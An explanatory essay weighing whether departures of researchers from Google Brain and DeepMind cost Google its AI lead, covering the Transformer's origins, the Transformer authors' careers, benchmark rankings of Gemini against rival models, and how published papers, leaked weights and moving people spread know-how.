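# Did the researchers who left Google erode its AI lead or spread frontier capability across the industry?

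## Google's AI laboratories and the researchers who left them

Google has run two of the most productive laboratories in artificial intelligence: Google Brain, which began inside the company in 2011, and DeepMind, a London firm it bought in 2014. Researchers there worked out many of the methods behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, and many of them have since left. Some went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Google to build the most capable AI systems, and others started companies. Observers disagree about how these departures affected Google. Some say it trained its own competitors and lost its lead to them, while others say it lost some well-known researchers but kept nearly everything important.

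### Language models, compute and the Transformer

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next in a text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are all built on language models that their makers have developed further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks.

A language model stores what it has learned in a very long list of numbers, which a computer sets through training. The computer has the model guess each next word in an enormous quantity of text, compares the guess with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After enough rounds, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason.

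Training and running AI models takes a huge amount of processing power, which the industry calls compute. Many laboratories use graphics chips, or GPUs, designed by the American company Nvidia. Google also has its own AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit), which it uses, rents out and sells. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best of its time, and a frontier laboratory is an organisation that can train one.

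Most of these models use the Transformer, a design that came out of Google. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* to improve machine translation. The best translation systems of the day mostly read a sentence in order, and each step had to wait for the one before it. This left much of the capacity of a chip that can do thousands of sums at once unused, and it made words that were far apart hard to connect. A Transformer compares each word directly with all the others. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, then builds a new description of the word by mixing in information from the rest of the sentence in those proportions. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", a well-trained model should give "cup" a heavy weight when it processes "it". The comparisons don't depend on one another, so a chip can do them all together during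 training.

On a standard English-to-German test, the new design scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. This was a large gain, more than two points above the previous best. Training the larger version took only three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips in a single machine, or about 2.3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, as cited by the law blog Inside Privacy. That is over four million times as many. A university group with one good machine could have repeated the 2017 experiment from the published description, but no one could repeat a present-day frontier run that way, however well they understood the idea.

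### Brain, DeepMind and the 2023 merger

Google Brain developed in Mountain View, California, close to the rest of the company and its computing systems. Its staff built TensorFlow, a free software toolkit for making neural networks, which include language models. Brain researchers wrote the Transformer paper with colleagues from the wider Google Research division.

DeepMind had a different character. Demis Hassabis co-founded it in 2010, when, as he recalled in a note to staff, many people thought of general AI as "a farfetched science fiction technology" (Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*). The laboratory made its name with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by rewards for certain outcomes. It built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.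 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

For nine years Google kept Brain and DeepMind separate, and a rivalry grew between them, according to The Next Web. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers feared for the company's search business and declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged the two laboratories into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023) reported the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Hassabis told staff that the new unit needed more speed and simpler decision-making, in effect admitting that two laboratories had been slower than one.

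Few people dispute the scientific record of Brain and DeepMind. Neowin's *Google merges its two AI teams, Brain and DeepMind* reproduces Pichai's own list of their work, which includes AlphaGo, AlphaFold, the Transformer and distillation, a technique for training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Google's rivals use several of these methods every day.

### Three waves of departures

The earliest departures, from 2015 to 2021, were mainly to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain in 2015 to help found it, and he was leading research there when the Transformer paper came out and OpenAI took up the idea. Dario Amodei moved from Brain to OpenAI in 2016. In 2021 he and several OpenAI colleagues left to start Anthropic, so some of what Google's alumni knew reached Anthropic through OpenAI.

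Researchers who left between 2021 and 2023 typically founded startups. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built Google's early chatbot LaMDA, founded the chatbot company Character.ai. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Shazeer left in frustration because Google was slow to turn the work into a product. Ashish Vaswani, who is listed first on the Transformer paper, co-founded Adept in the same period. After ChatGPT's release, investors offered a great deal of money to people with backgrounds like theirs.

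The departures between 2024 and 2026 included some of Google's most senior scientists. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees and a leading expert on reinforcement learning, left to found Ineffable Intelligence. Jumper went to Anthropic in June 2026. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee of 27 years, announced in August that he was leaving to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. But Alphabet is a founding investor in the company and will supply its computing power, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

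The dates are chosen for convenience, and some careers fall on both sides of them. "Attention Is All You Need," the Transformer paper, had eight authors, whose careers are the best-known example. All eight left Google over about six years, and one came back and left again.

| Author | After Google |
|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Left in early 2017, before the paper was finished; co-founded Near, now a blockchain company |
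| Aidan Gomez | An intern at the time; co-founded Cohere, which sells AI software to businesses, in 2019 |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Joined OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-founded Inceptive, a biotechnology company |
| Ashish Vaswani | Co-founded Adept and then Essential AI; Nvidia hired him and his team in June 2026 |
| Niki Parmar | Co-founded Adept and then Essential AI with Vaswani |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founded Character.ai in 2021; returned to Google in 2024; left for OpenAI in June 2026 |
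| Llion Jones | The last to go, in 2023; co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo |

The departure from Google of all eight researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" is weaker evidence on this question than writers often suggest. Only Kaiser went directly to a laboratory already competing with Google at the frontier. Uszkoreit applied the transformer to medicine, and Polosukhin left before anyone knew how well it would work.

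Shazeer returned to Google when it paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.ai's technology and hired him, De Freitas and part of their team. In this kind of license-and-hire deal, the buyer pays for a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. The arrangement was unusual, but the industry has since used it more than once. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Gemini and stayed in that role until OpenAI recruited him.

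### The rival accounts

In July 2023, the week Jones confirmed his exit, a column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) gave a clear early statement of the view that the departures hurt Google, saying that for all its talent, "competing firms were the ones to capitalize on its big discovery". But that complaint is about the Transformer, and any rival could read the Transformer paper, whoever employed its authors. A better version of the argument is that researchers take with them what the papers leave out. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* says that star researchers have judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, and that they attract other sought-after scientists. Know-how that documents do not fully convey is usually called tacit knowledge. If it decides who builds the best models, then a move from Google to OpenAI both weakens Google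 and strengthens a competitor, and it may set off further resignations.

Defenders of this view can also argue that Google would not have spent a reported $2.7 billion on a deal to bring back two chatbot researchers and some of their colleagues if it thought they were easy to replace, even though part of the money paid for technology. They can also point out that in June 2026, after the third wave had begun, Kahn found that Google's top models often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards, behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and some Chinese laboratories. Their claim is that Google trained the people who overtook it, and that it would still be ahead had they stayed.

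Google's leaders disagree. On the day of Dean's announcement, Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Google had the talent, compute and products to lead. "We are the only company that has the full stack," Hassabis wrote, meaning everything from data centres and cloud services to models and applications. The Gemini app alone had more than 950 million monthly users. Researchers who leave cannot take Google's chip programme, search engine or cash with them. Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to a CNBC article excerpted in The Week's *Google* (2026). It can also use some of its wealth to hire researchers, including those who left.

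The two executives were reassuring their staff on a bad day, so they were not neutral witnesses. But Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and has no such stake, told Nolan much the same in August 2026. He said Google could do very well in AI overall even without a frontier model, because it owns so many of the other layers. Stronger evidence came in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 outperformed every rival model after two waves of departures, and OpenAI declared its own code red. This seems to count against the view that Google lost its ability to compete when the researchers left, but Shazeer was by then back at Google and helping to lead Gemini. Each side can therefore read the episode its own way, as proof that money buys talent back or that the talent mattered all along.

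Both accounts may be right, because much of the disagreement is about different things. Researchers who change employers take their know-how with them, but it also stays with their former colleagues and in the code they wrote together, so it can spread through an industry without their old employer falling behind. The old employer does lose their future work, and how much that matters depends on who takes over. A company can also lose the best model and keep the strongest business. Hill-Smith's remark is about the business, whereas the leaderboards that worried Kahn measure only the models.

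The departures may not have mattered much either way, though this possibility gets less attention. Martin Peers of The Information wrote that the news of the August 2026 changes "doesn't mean much". In his account, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis that day, had already been running the laboratory day to day, and Dean had become less central to Gemini. Three DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the late arrival of Google's next flagship model on a failure to prioritize AI coding abilities. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, well before Shazeer and Jumper resigned.

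Some of the resignations that look like the cause of Google's troubles may have been a result of them. Shazeer left in 2021 because Google would not ship what he had built, and employees told Nolan that frustration at being behind was among the reasons people were leaving in 2026. If Google's troubles did drive researchers out, keeping them would not by itself have led the company to release a better product.

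## What it means for Google to have had a lead

People who argue over whether Google lost its AI lead often mean different things by "lead". Google could be ahead in research, model capability, products or resources, and the evidence for each is different.

A company has a research lead if it produces more of the ideas that the rest of the field goes on to use. It has a capability lead if it has a better model than any rival. It has a product lead if more people use what it offers, or if they pay more for it. It has a resource lead if it has more of what research and products require, chiefly chips, data and money. One lead can help a company win another but doesn't guarantee it. National figures show that a country can lead in research without leading in models. China leads the world in AI publications and citations, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the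 university's survey of the field, yet in 2025 American organisations produced 59 notable models and Chinese ones 35.

A company declines in absolute terms when its own work gets worse, and in relative terms when its rivals improve faster than it does. Google's models improved over these years, so any decline in capability was relative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores Google's best model at about 115 in May 2023, 127 in May 2024, 145 in March 2025 and 155 in February 2026.

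A company can fall behind its rivals for reasons unrelated to departing researchers, such as a rival raising more money or a manager deciding not to release a product. The critics' claim is narrower. It is usually called erosion, and it means a loss of lead that would not have happened had the researchers stayed. To support it, they have to show both that Google fell from first place to third and that the departures caused the fall.

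### Measuring a capability lead

Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A few organisations combine many benchmarks into a single number. Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten tests. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 benchmarks and places old and new models on one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on that scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

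Scores like these can be used to measure a lead by rank, by points, or by months, and the three measures can conflict. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and ranked first on the Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher (126.5 against 126.2), and each score is uncertain by several points, so the two models were level when measured by points. OpenAI looks far stronger when the lead is measured in months, because it had reached practically the same level almost a year earlier.

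Points don't convert neatly into months either. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

Leads have also become short. Between GPT-4's release and June 2026, 17 models took first place on the Capabilities Index and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some led by less than the margin of error, so a stricter rule would lengthen several of the leads. Even so, it is common for a laboratory to lose first place after a month, and the loss need not mean that its staff did anything wrong.

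### Google before ChatGPT

Google's research lead is the easiest to document. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared companies by publications, citations, the size of their training runs and their contributions to new algorithms. They found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed a large fraction of the innovations behind language models and had carried out some of the largest training runs. This puts Google in a leading group of three but doesn't show that it led the other two. The comparison would be hard to repeat today because, according to Stanford HAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders may therefore not know if one of them has since pulled ahead in research.

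Google also had plenty of chips, data and cash throughout the period, which its critics rarely deny. Its products included the leading search engine but no chatbot the public could use.

Google's models are harder to rank. Epoch AI has extended its scores back to December 2021 but warns that those from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and Artificial Analysis started its index only in January 2024. So there is no good measure for the years when Google is supposed to have had the best models. It may well have had them, but the evidence is mostly its research record and the recollections of people who worked there.

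LaMDA is the hard case because Google had the chatbot in 2021 but still hadn't released it when OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. At a company-wide meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, replied that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported the worry that a chatbot would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Gizmodo reported that executives feared such mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products.

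### Whether an unreleased model counts

If a capability lead means having a better model than any rival, it should not matter whether the company has released that model. The company can still study an unreleased model, use it internally and build its next model on it.

But in BGR's account of the meeting, Pichai and Dean said only that Google had capabilities similar to ChatGPT's, not that it had a better model. They had an obvious reason to be generous to Google, since its employees had just asked whether the company had blundered. Outsiders could not check the claim by running the two systems side by side.

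Google's next launches give some indirect evidence of how strong its unreleased models were. Google presented its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. The demonstration went badly, and Mollman (2023) describes staff questioning Pichai about the company's plans at another meeting in March. One bad demonstration is a poor test of a model, but it does suggest that Google had no finished rival to ChatGPT ready to release. Later that spring Google released PaLM 2, whose largest version Epoch AI scores at 115, against 126 for GPT-4. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but the gap is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Google had been holding back a much stronger model.

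If LaMDA counts toward Google's lead, so must the models that Google's rivals did not release right away. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place from the end of March 2025 until OpenAI released o3 in mid-April. OpenAI had announced o3 the previous December. If the version it had then was as good as the one it released, OpenAI was ahead throughout those weeks.

Artificial Analysis sensibly distinguishes the highest-scoring model from the best one people can use. In June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on its index but nobody could use it, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed it as the leader and named Claude Opus 4.8 as the most intelligent model available. The same distinction applies to Google in 2022, which may have had a model about as capable as OpenAI's but had no product to compete with ChatGPT.

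Google's caution about releasing LaMDA came before Noam Shazeer's departure and helped cause it. Shazeer might have persuaded the company to release it if he had stayed another year. But Google's managers made the decision to keep LaMDA from the public, so the lost head start in chatbots is a weak example of departures eroding Google's lead.

### First place in November 2025 and February 2026

Google took a long time to catch up after ChatGPT. Its first model to score above the original GPT-4 on the Capabilities Index was a May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out fourteen months after GPT-4. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o.

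On November 18, 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which topped Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, three points above OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It ranked first on five of the index's ten tests and beat the previous best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, by more than ten percentage points. Artificial Analysis wrote in *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) that Google had the leading language model "for the first time". That is true on its own index, but Google had already led the Capabilities Index for a few weeks that spring. Praas, Ríos and Balland wrote in *Google is back on top* (2025) that Gemini 3 had ended exactly three years in which Google lagged behind.

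OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later. GPT-5.2 Pro passed Gemini 3 Pro on the Capabilities Index, and GPT-5.2 tied it at 73 points on the Intelligence Index, Aigazine reported. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three of its ten tests and changed the weights. Gemini 3 Pro fell from joint first to third even though the models had not changed, but only two points separated the top three, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in*.

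Google retook the lead on the Intelligence Index on February 19, 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57. Claude Opus 4.6 had 53 and GPT-5.2 had 51, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. But Gemini 3.1 Pro never ranked first on the Capabilities Index.

| Date | Index | Google's best model | Best rival | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
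| March 2025 | Capabilities | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | o1, 142.7 | 2 points ahead |
| November 2025 | Capabilities | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 2.8 points ahead |
| November 2025 | Intelligence, version 3.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | 3 points ahead |
| December 2025 | Capabilities | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 2 points behind |
| December 2025 | Intelligence, version 3.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 73 | GPT-5.2, 73 | Level |
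| January 2026 | Intelligence, version 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 48 | GPT-5.2, 50 | 2 points behind |
| February 2026 | Intelligence, version 4.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | 4 points ahead |
| February 2026 | Capabilities | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 1.6 points behind |

Part of the February disagreement may be due to which models each organisation tested. Epoch AI ranks two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2 Pro, above Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither appears among the leading scores that The Decoder listed. But this can't explain the whole disagreement, because the two indexes also differ on Claude Opus 4.6, which was four points behind Gemini on one and slightly ahead on the other. Epoch AI's Capabilities scores also change slightly whenever new results come in. In an earlier set, Gemini 3.1 Pro was third instead of fourth, and only 0.8 points behind the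 leader.

The choice of tests matters too. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on six of the ten tests in the Intelligence Index, including those for scientific reasoning, factual knowledge and coding. But on GDPval-AA, which tests models on realistic office work, it came behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026). It also trailed in some rankings based on users' preferences, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. A model can have the highest average even if many customers would be better off with another one. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than half as much to run through the index as Claude Opus 4.6, an advantage that a capability score doesn't measure but that could matter a good deal for a product lead.

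Converting Google's deficit on the Capabilities Index into months adds further uncertainty. Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so the trailing model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to estimate the lag: count from the nearest leading model above the trailing model's score, count from the nearest one below it, or fit smooth lines to the scores and compare the lines. GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to score higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counting from its release puts Google ten weeks behind. Counting from the nearest leader below, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro, gives thirteen weeks. A crude version of the smooth-line method, dividing the 1.6-point gap by the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, gives six weeks.

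Google is best described as at or very near the front in February 2026, though individual numbers can be used to argue that it was clearly first or clearly behind.

### Why 57 became 30

The tests in the Intelligence Index became harder during 2026, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by almost half in seven months without the model getting worse. It scored 57 in February, 46 in June and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), 30 at the end of September.

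Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. Five of the ten tests in the February version remained in September in roughly the same form, and they made up half of the total weight. The other half came from new or substantially rebuilt tests. One of these was Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 54% of the tasks in the version used in February, but only about 4% in the version that Artificial Analysis had adopted by September.

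In the rebuilding, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, because the best models answer nearly all of them correctly and the test no longer distinguishes between them. It also doubled the weight of private test material to 40%, because laboratories can tune their models to questions they have seen. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that an August update, which mainly improved the grading, raised scores slightly but left the rankings much the same.

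The fall from 57 to 30 therefore can't measure Google's decline, because the two scores come from different versions of the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far behind by the end of September, but the evidence is its score of 30 against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same version.

The scores also don't show whether Google's lead grew between November 2025 and February 2026. Its three-point lead in November was measured on version 3.0, on which the best models reached 73, and its four-point lead in February was measured on version 4.0, on which the same models scored around 50.

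### The lead each side has in mind

When critics say Google lost its lead, they mostly mean its lead in research and capability. Their complaint that other companies made the money from the Transformer is about products, where the example of LaMDA suggests that Google's own caution caused much of the damage.

When Google's leaders talk about a lead, they mostly mean resources and products. Most of Hassabis's "full stack" would be just as valuable in a month when Anthropic had the best model.

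The main disagreement between the two sides is about capability. Critics usually argue that Google lost its lead in capability, but no reliable measurement shows that it had one before 2025. Its executives claimed only to be level with OpenAI in 2022. A stronger argument is that a company with Google's research and resources should have had the best models from the start, and would have had them if fewer of its researchers had left. This argument does not require proof of an early lead, but it depends even more on what those researchers would have achieved at Google.

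## How Google's ideas reached its rivals: published papers and moving people

A researcher who leaves Google for OpenAI can teach OpenAI only what its staff don't already know. Whether departures gave rivals Google's best ideas therefore depends on how much the rivals could have learned in other ways.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone has written down well enough for a stranger to use. The formula at the centre of the Transformer is a good example. For every word in a sentence, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. If Q, K and V are tables holding these lists for the whole sentence, and d is the length of each key, the model compares and mixes the words by computing

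softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Multiplying Q by Kᵀ (the table K turned on its side) gives a score for each pair of words. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large when the keys are long. Softmax turns each word's scores into weights, and multiplying by V mixes the values using those weights. A good programmer who has never met Vaswani or Shazeer could turn this line into working code in an afternoon.

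The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, or know-how that documents do not fully convey. As he put it in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". A few years later, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None had managed it from written sources alone, and those who succeeded had been in touch with people from a laboratory that already had a working one.

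Training a large AI model takes know-how of this kind too. Engineers have to recognise from a graph that a training run is going wrong, and guess which ideas that help a small model will still help one a thousand times bigger. However, much of what outsiders don't know about Google's models isn't tacit, but written down in internal documents and code that the company keeps secret. A researcher who changes jobs may remember some of these secrets, but a leaked file could reveal them just as well, whereas tacit knowledge can only be passed on by a person who has it.

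### Papers and open code

Google used to publish a great deal. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to figures Sifted reported. Readers of a good paper learn the idea, the settings used and how well it worked. The results can be as valuable as the idea, because an engineer who knows that something works can justify spending months on it. But authors rarely describe all their failed attempts, and they often keep back their data and the software they use to run thousands of chips efficiently.

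Releasing code fills some of these gaps. Vaswani and colleagues put theirs online, and Google's TensorFlow toolkit was free, so outsiders could start from a working Transformer instead of a description. Readers can see from the code exactly what the program does, but usually not why its authors chose that design.

### Weights, outputs and the "no moat" memo

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who has them can run and adapt the model without the data, skill or money that went into training it, but they still don't know how to train the next one.

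The best-known account of how far outsiders could get this way is a document that Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated in early April 2023. He argued that Google was losing its edge in AI to open-source developers, not to OpenAI (Fortune, 2023). The text leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it that May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors.

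Sernau's main example was LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Someone leaked its weights within a week. By mid-March, hobbyists were adapting it on a single consumer graphics card, using a technique that trains a small add-on without changing the original weights. According to Sernau, they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. His comparison understates the total cost, because the $100 paid only for the add-on and Meta had already paid to train the underlying model.

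Other developers trained their models on the output of a finished product. A team from several universities built Vicuna for about $300 by training LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. In more than half of comparisons, human raters either preferred Koala, a Berkeley model from the same period, to ChatGPT or had no preference. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper by largely the same Berkeley team, found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but much less of its accuracy, and that the human raters had mostly noticed the style.

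Rivals can also learn from a product that people want it. ChatGPT made many of the mistakes Google's managers had feared, and the public used it anyway.

Sernau also wrote that researchers were leaving Google so regularly that "we can assume" its competitors "know everything we know". Until Google stopped OpenAI from poaching its senior staff, he argued, "secrecy is a moot point". But he gave no example of an idea that a departing researcher had taken to a competitor. His timeline of open-source breakthroughs runs from February to April 2023, and he credited them to leaked weights, published methods and public data, and none to a former Google employee.

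His argument also doesn't explain OpenAI's lead. Knowing everything Google knew would explain how OpenAI caught up, but OpenAI had just released GPT-4, which Google took more than a year to beat. OpenAI must have known something that Google didn't, or done more with the same knowledge. Sernau's larger prediction, that open-source models would eclipse OpenAI's, has not come true, since the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by several months. Hassabis said in an interview that summer that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

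### OpenAI and the Transformer

OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the Transformer paper. Most of the paper's eight authors still worked at Google then, including Kaiser, who did not join OpenAI until 2021.

OpenAI's researchers were already training networks to predict text before the Transformer existed. In April 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever described a network they had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. It used an older design that read the text in order. For GPT, Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues switched to a Transformer and trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, which took a month on eight GPUs. After further training for particular tasks, GPT beat the previous best results on nine of the twelve tests they tried.

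OpenAI's researchers designed GPT to predict the next word, so they used a version of the Transformer in which each word can draw only on the words before it. They cited a second Google paper for this version, published in early 2018, whose authors included Kaiser and Shazeer. Two of the Transformer's inventors therefore helped OpenAI build GPT by publishing their research while they worked at Google.

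Even if all eight Transformer authors had stayed at Google, OpenAI would still have had everything it needed from them to build GPT, because Google had published the design. Sutskever's departure might have mattered, however. He left too early to bring the Transformer with him, but he had worked on machine translation with neural networks at Google Brain and was well placed to see what the new design was good for. Companies need people who can tell which of the year's thousands of papers deserve a large share of the computing budget. Losing that judgement was a real loss for Google, and without Sutskever, OpenAI might have been slower to see the Transformer's value.

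Google in turn benefited from OpenAI's openness. In October 2018, Google researchers released BERT, a Transformer that soon improved many language tools. They made one version the same size as OpenAI's GPT to compare the two.

### Chinchilla and Mistral

Every developer of language models had to decide whether to use a fixed amount of compute to train a bigger model or to train a smaller one on more text. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published an answer. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A laboratory with fixed compute must therefore reduce D if it increases N.

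Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) should grow at the same rate. A laboratory with four times as much compute should double both. By that rule, the industry had been building models that were too big and training them on too little data. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 5.0 × 10^23 operations. To test the rule, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests and needed far less compute to run.

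DeepMind had to train hundreds of models to find this out, but a reader of the paper could apply it by multiplying a model's parameter count by about 20 to get the number of training tokens. In March 2023, the chip company Cerebras used the paper's recommended proportions to train a set of models with GPT-3's design. They easily beat earlier copies of GPT-3, according to the timeline in Sernau's memo.

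Arthur Mensch, who co-wrote the paper, left DeepMind in 2023 to help found Mistral, a French company that trains language models. The rule had been public for a year by then, so Mistral's staff could have learned it without him.

They would have lacked Mensch's experience of running the experiments, whose value is harder to judge. DeepMind had not released the measurements behind the paper, so when Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues tried in 2024 to check one of its three methods of estimating the best proportions, they had to reconstruct the data from a graph. They found that the published numbers for that method fitted the data badly and disagreed with the other two methods. A member of the original team might have known which estimate to trust. But Mistral's other two founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on LLaMA at Meta, so they also knew how to train a good model of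 modest size. Mistral could probably have found most of the know-how it needed outside Google.

### DeepMind's publication rules

Both cases date from a time when Google published its best work on language models fairly freely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes the change as a tougher internal review, with a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive. Researchers found it particularly hard to publish work that revealed a commercially valuable technique or a weakness in a Google product. DeepMind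 replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to protect its teams' ability to contribute to research.

At its recent pace, the frontier advances about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index during a six-month embargo, more than twice the largest lead Google has held there. No single paper will add 7 points to a lab's score, but a rival that has to wait six months for Google's results will often have found its own answer or moved on to another problem.

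Stricter publication rules also make departures more important. When Google published its methods, much of what a rival learned by hiring one of its researchers was already available in its papers. As Google publishes less, a larger share of its knowledge can reach rivals only through people or leaks. A researcher who left in 2026 could therefore have brought a competitor more new knowledge than an equally talented one who left in 2018.

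The rules may have encouraged people to leave. Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data tracks the careers of AI researchers, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring had weakened around the time it tightened the rules. Zeki's researchers think the change may have made the laboratory less attractive to people who want to publish, though the timing is at most weak evidence of this. Staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned low morale, cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public.

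### Gemini's unpublished methods

Google has published Gemini's test results but much less about how it trains the models. When Shazeer moved from Gemini to OpenAI in June 2026, he presumably knew what had gone into the training data, which design changes had helped and which had wasted months of compute. OpenAI's staff could not have learned most of this from published work. Departures like his are the most likely to have given rivals Google's best ideas, if any have.

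Nobody outside Google and OpenAI can check whether OpenAI has adopted a Google method. OpenAI has no reason to announce it, and doing so might invite a lawsuit. Axios reported that laboratories place "extraordinary value" on the few people who know how to direct AI research, even while they race to automate it. High pay for researchers is sometimes offered as evidence that methods have moved, but it doesn't show how much of a salary is for knowledge of Gemini, because the employer is also paying for what the recruit will do next.

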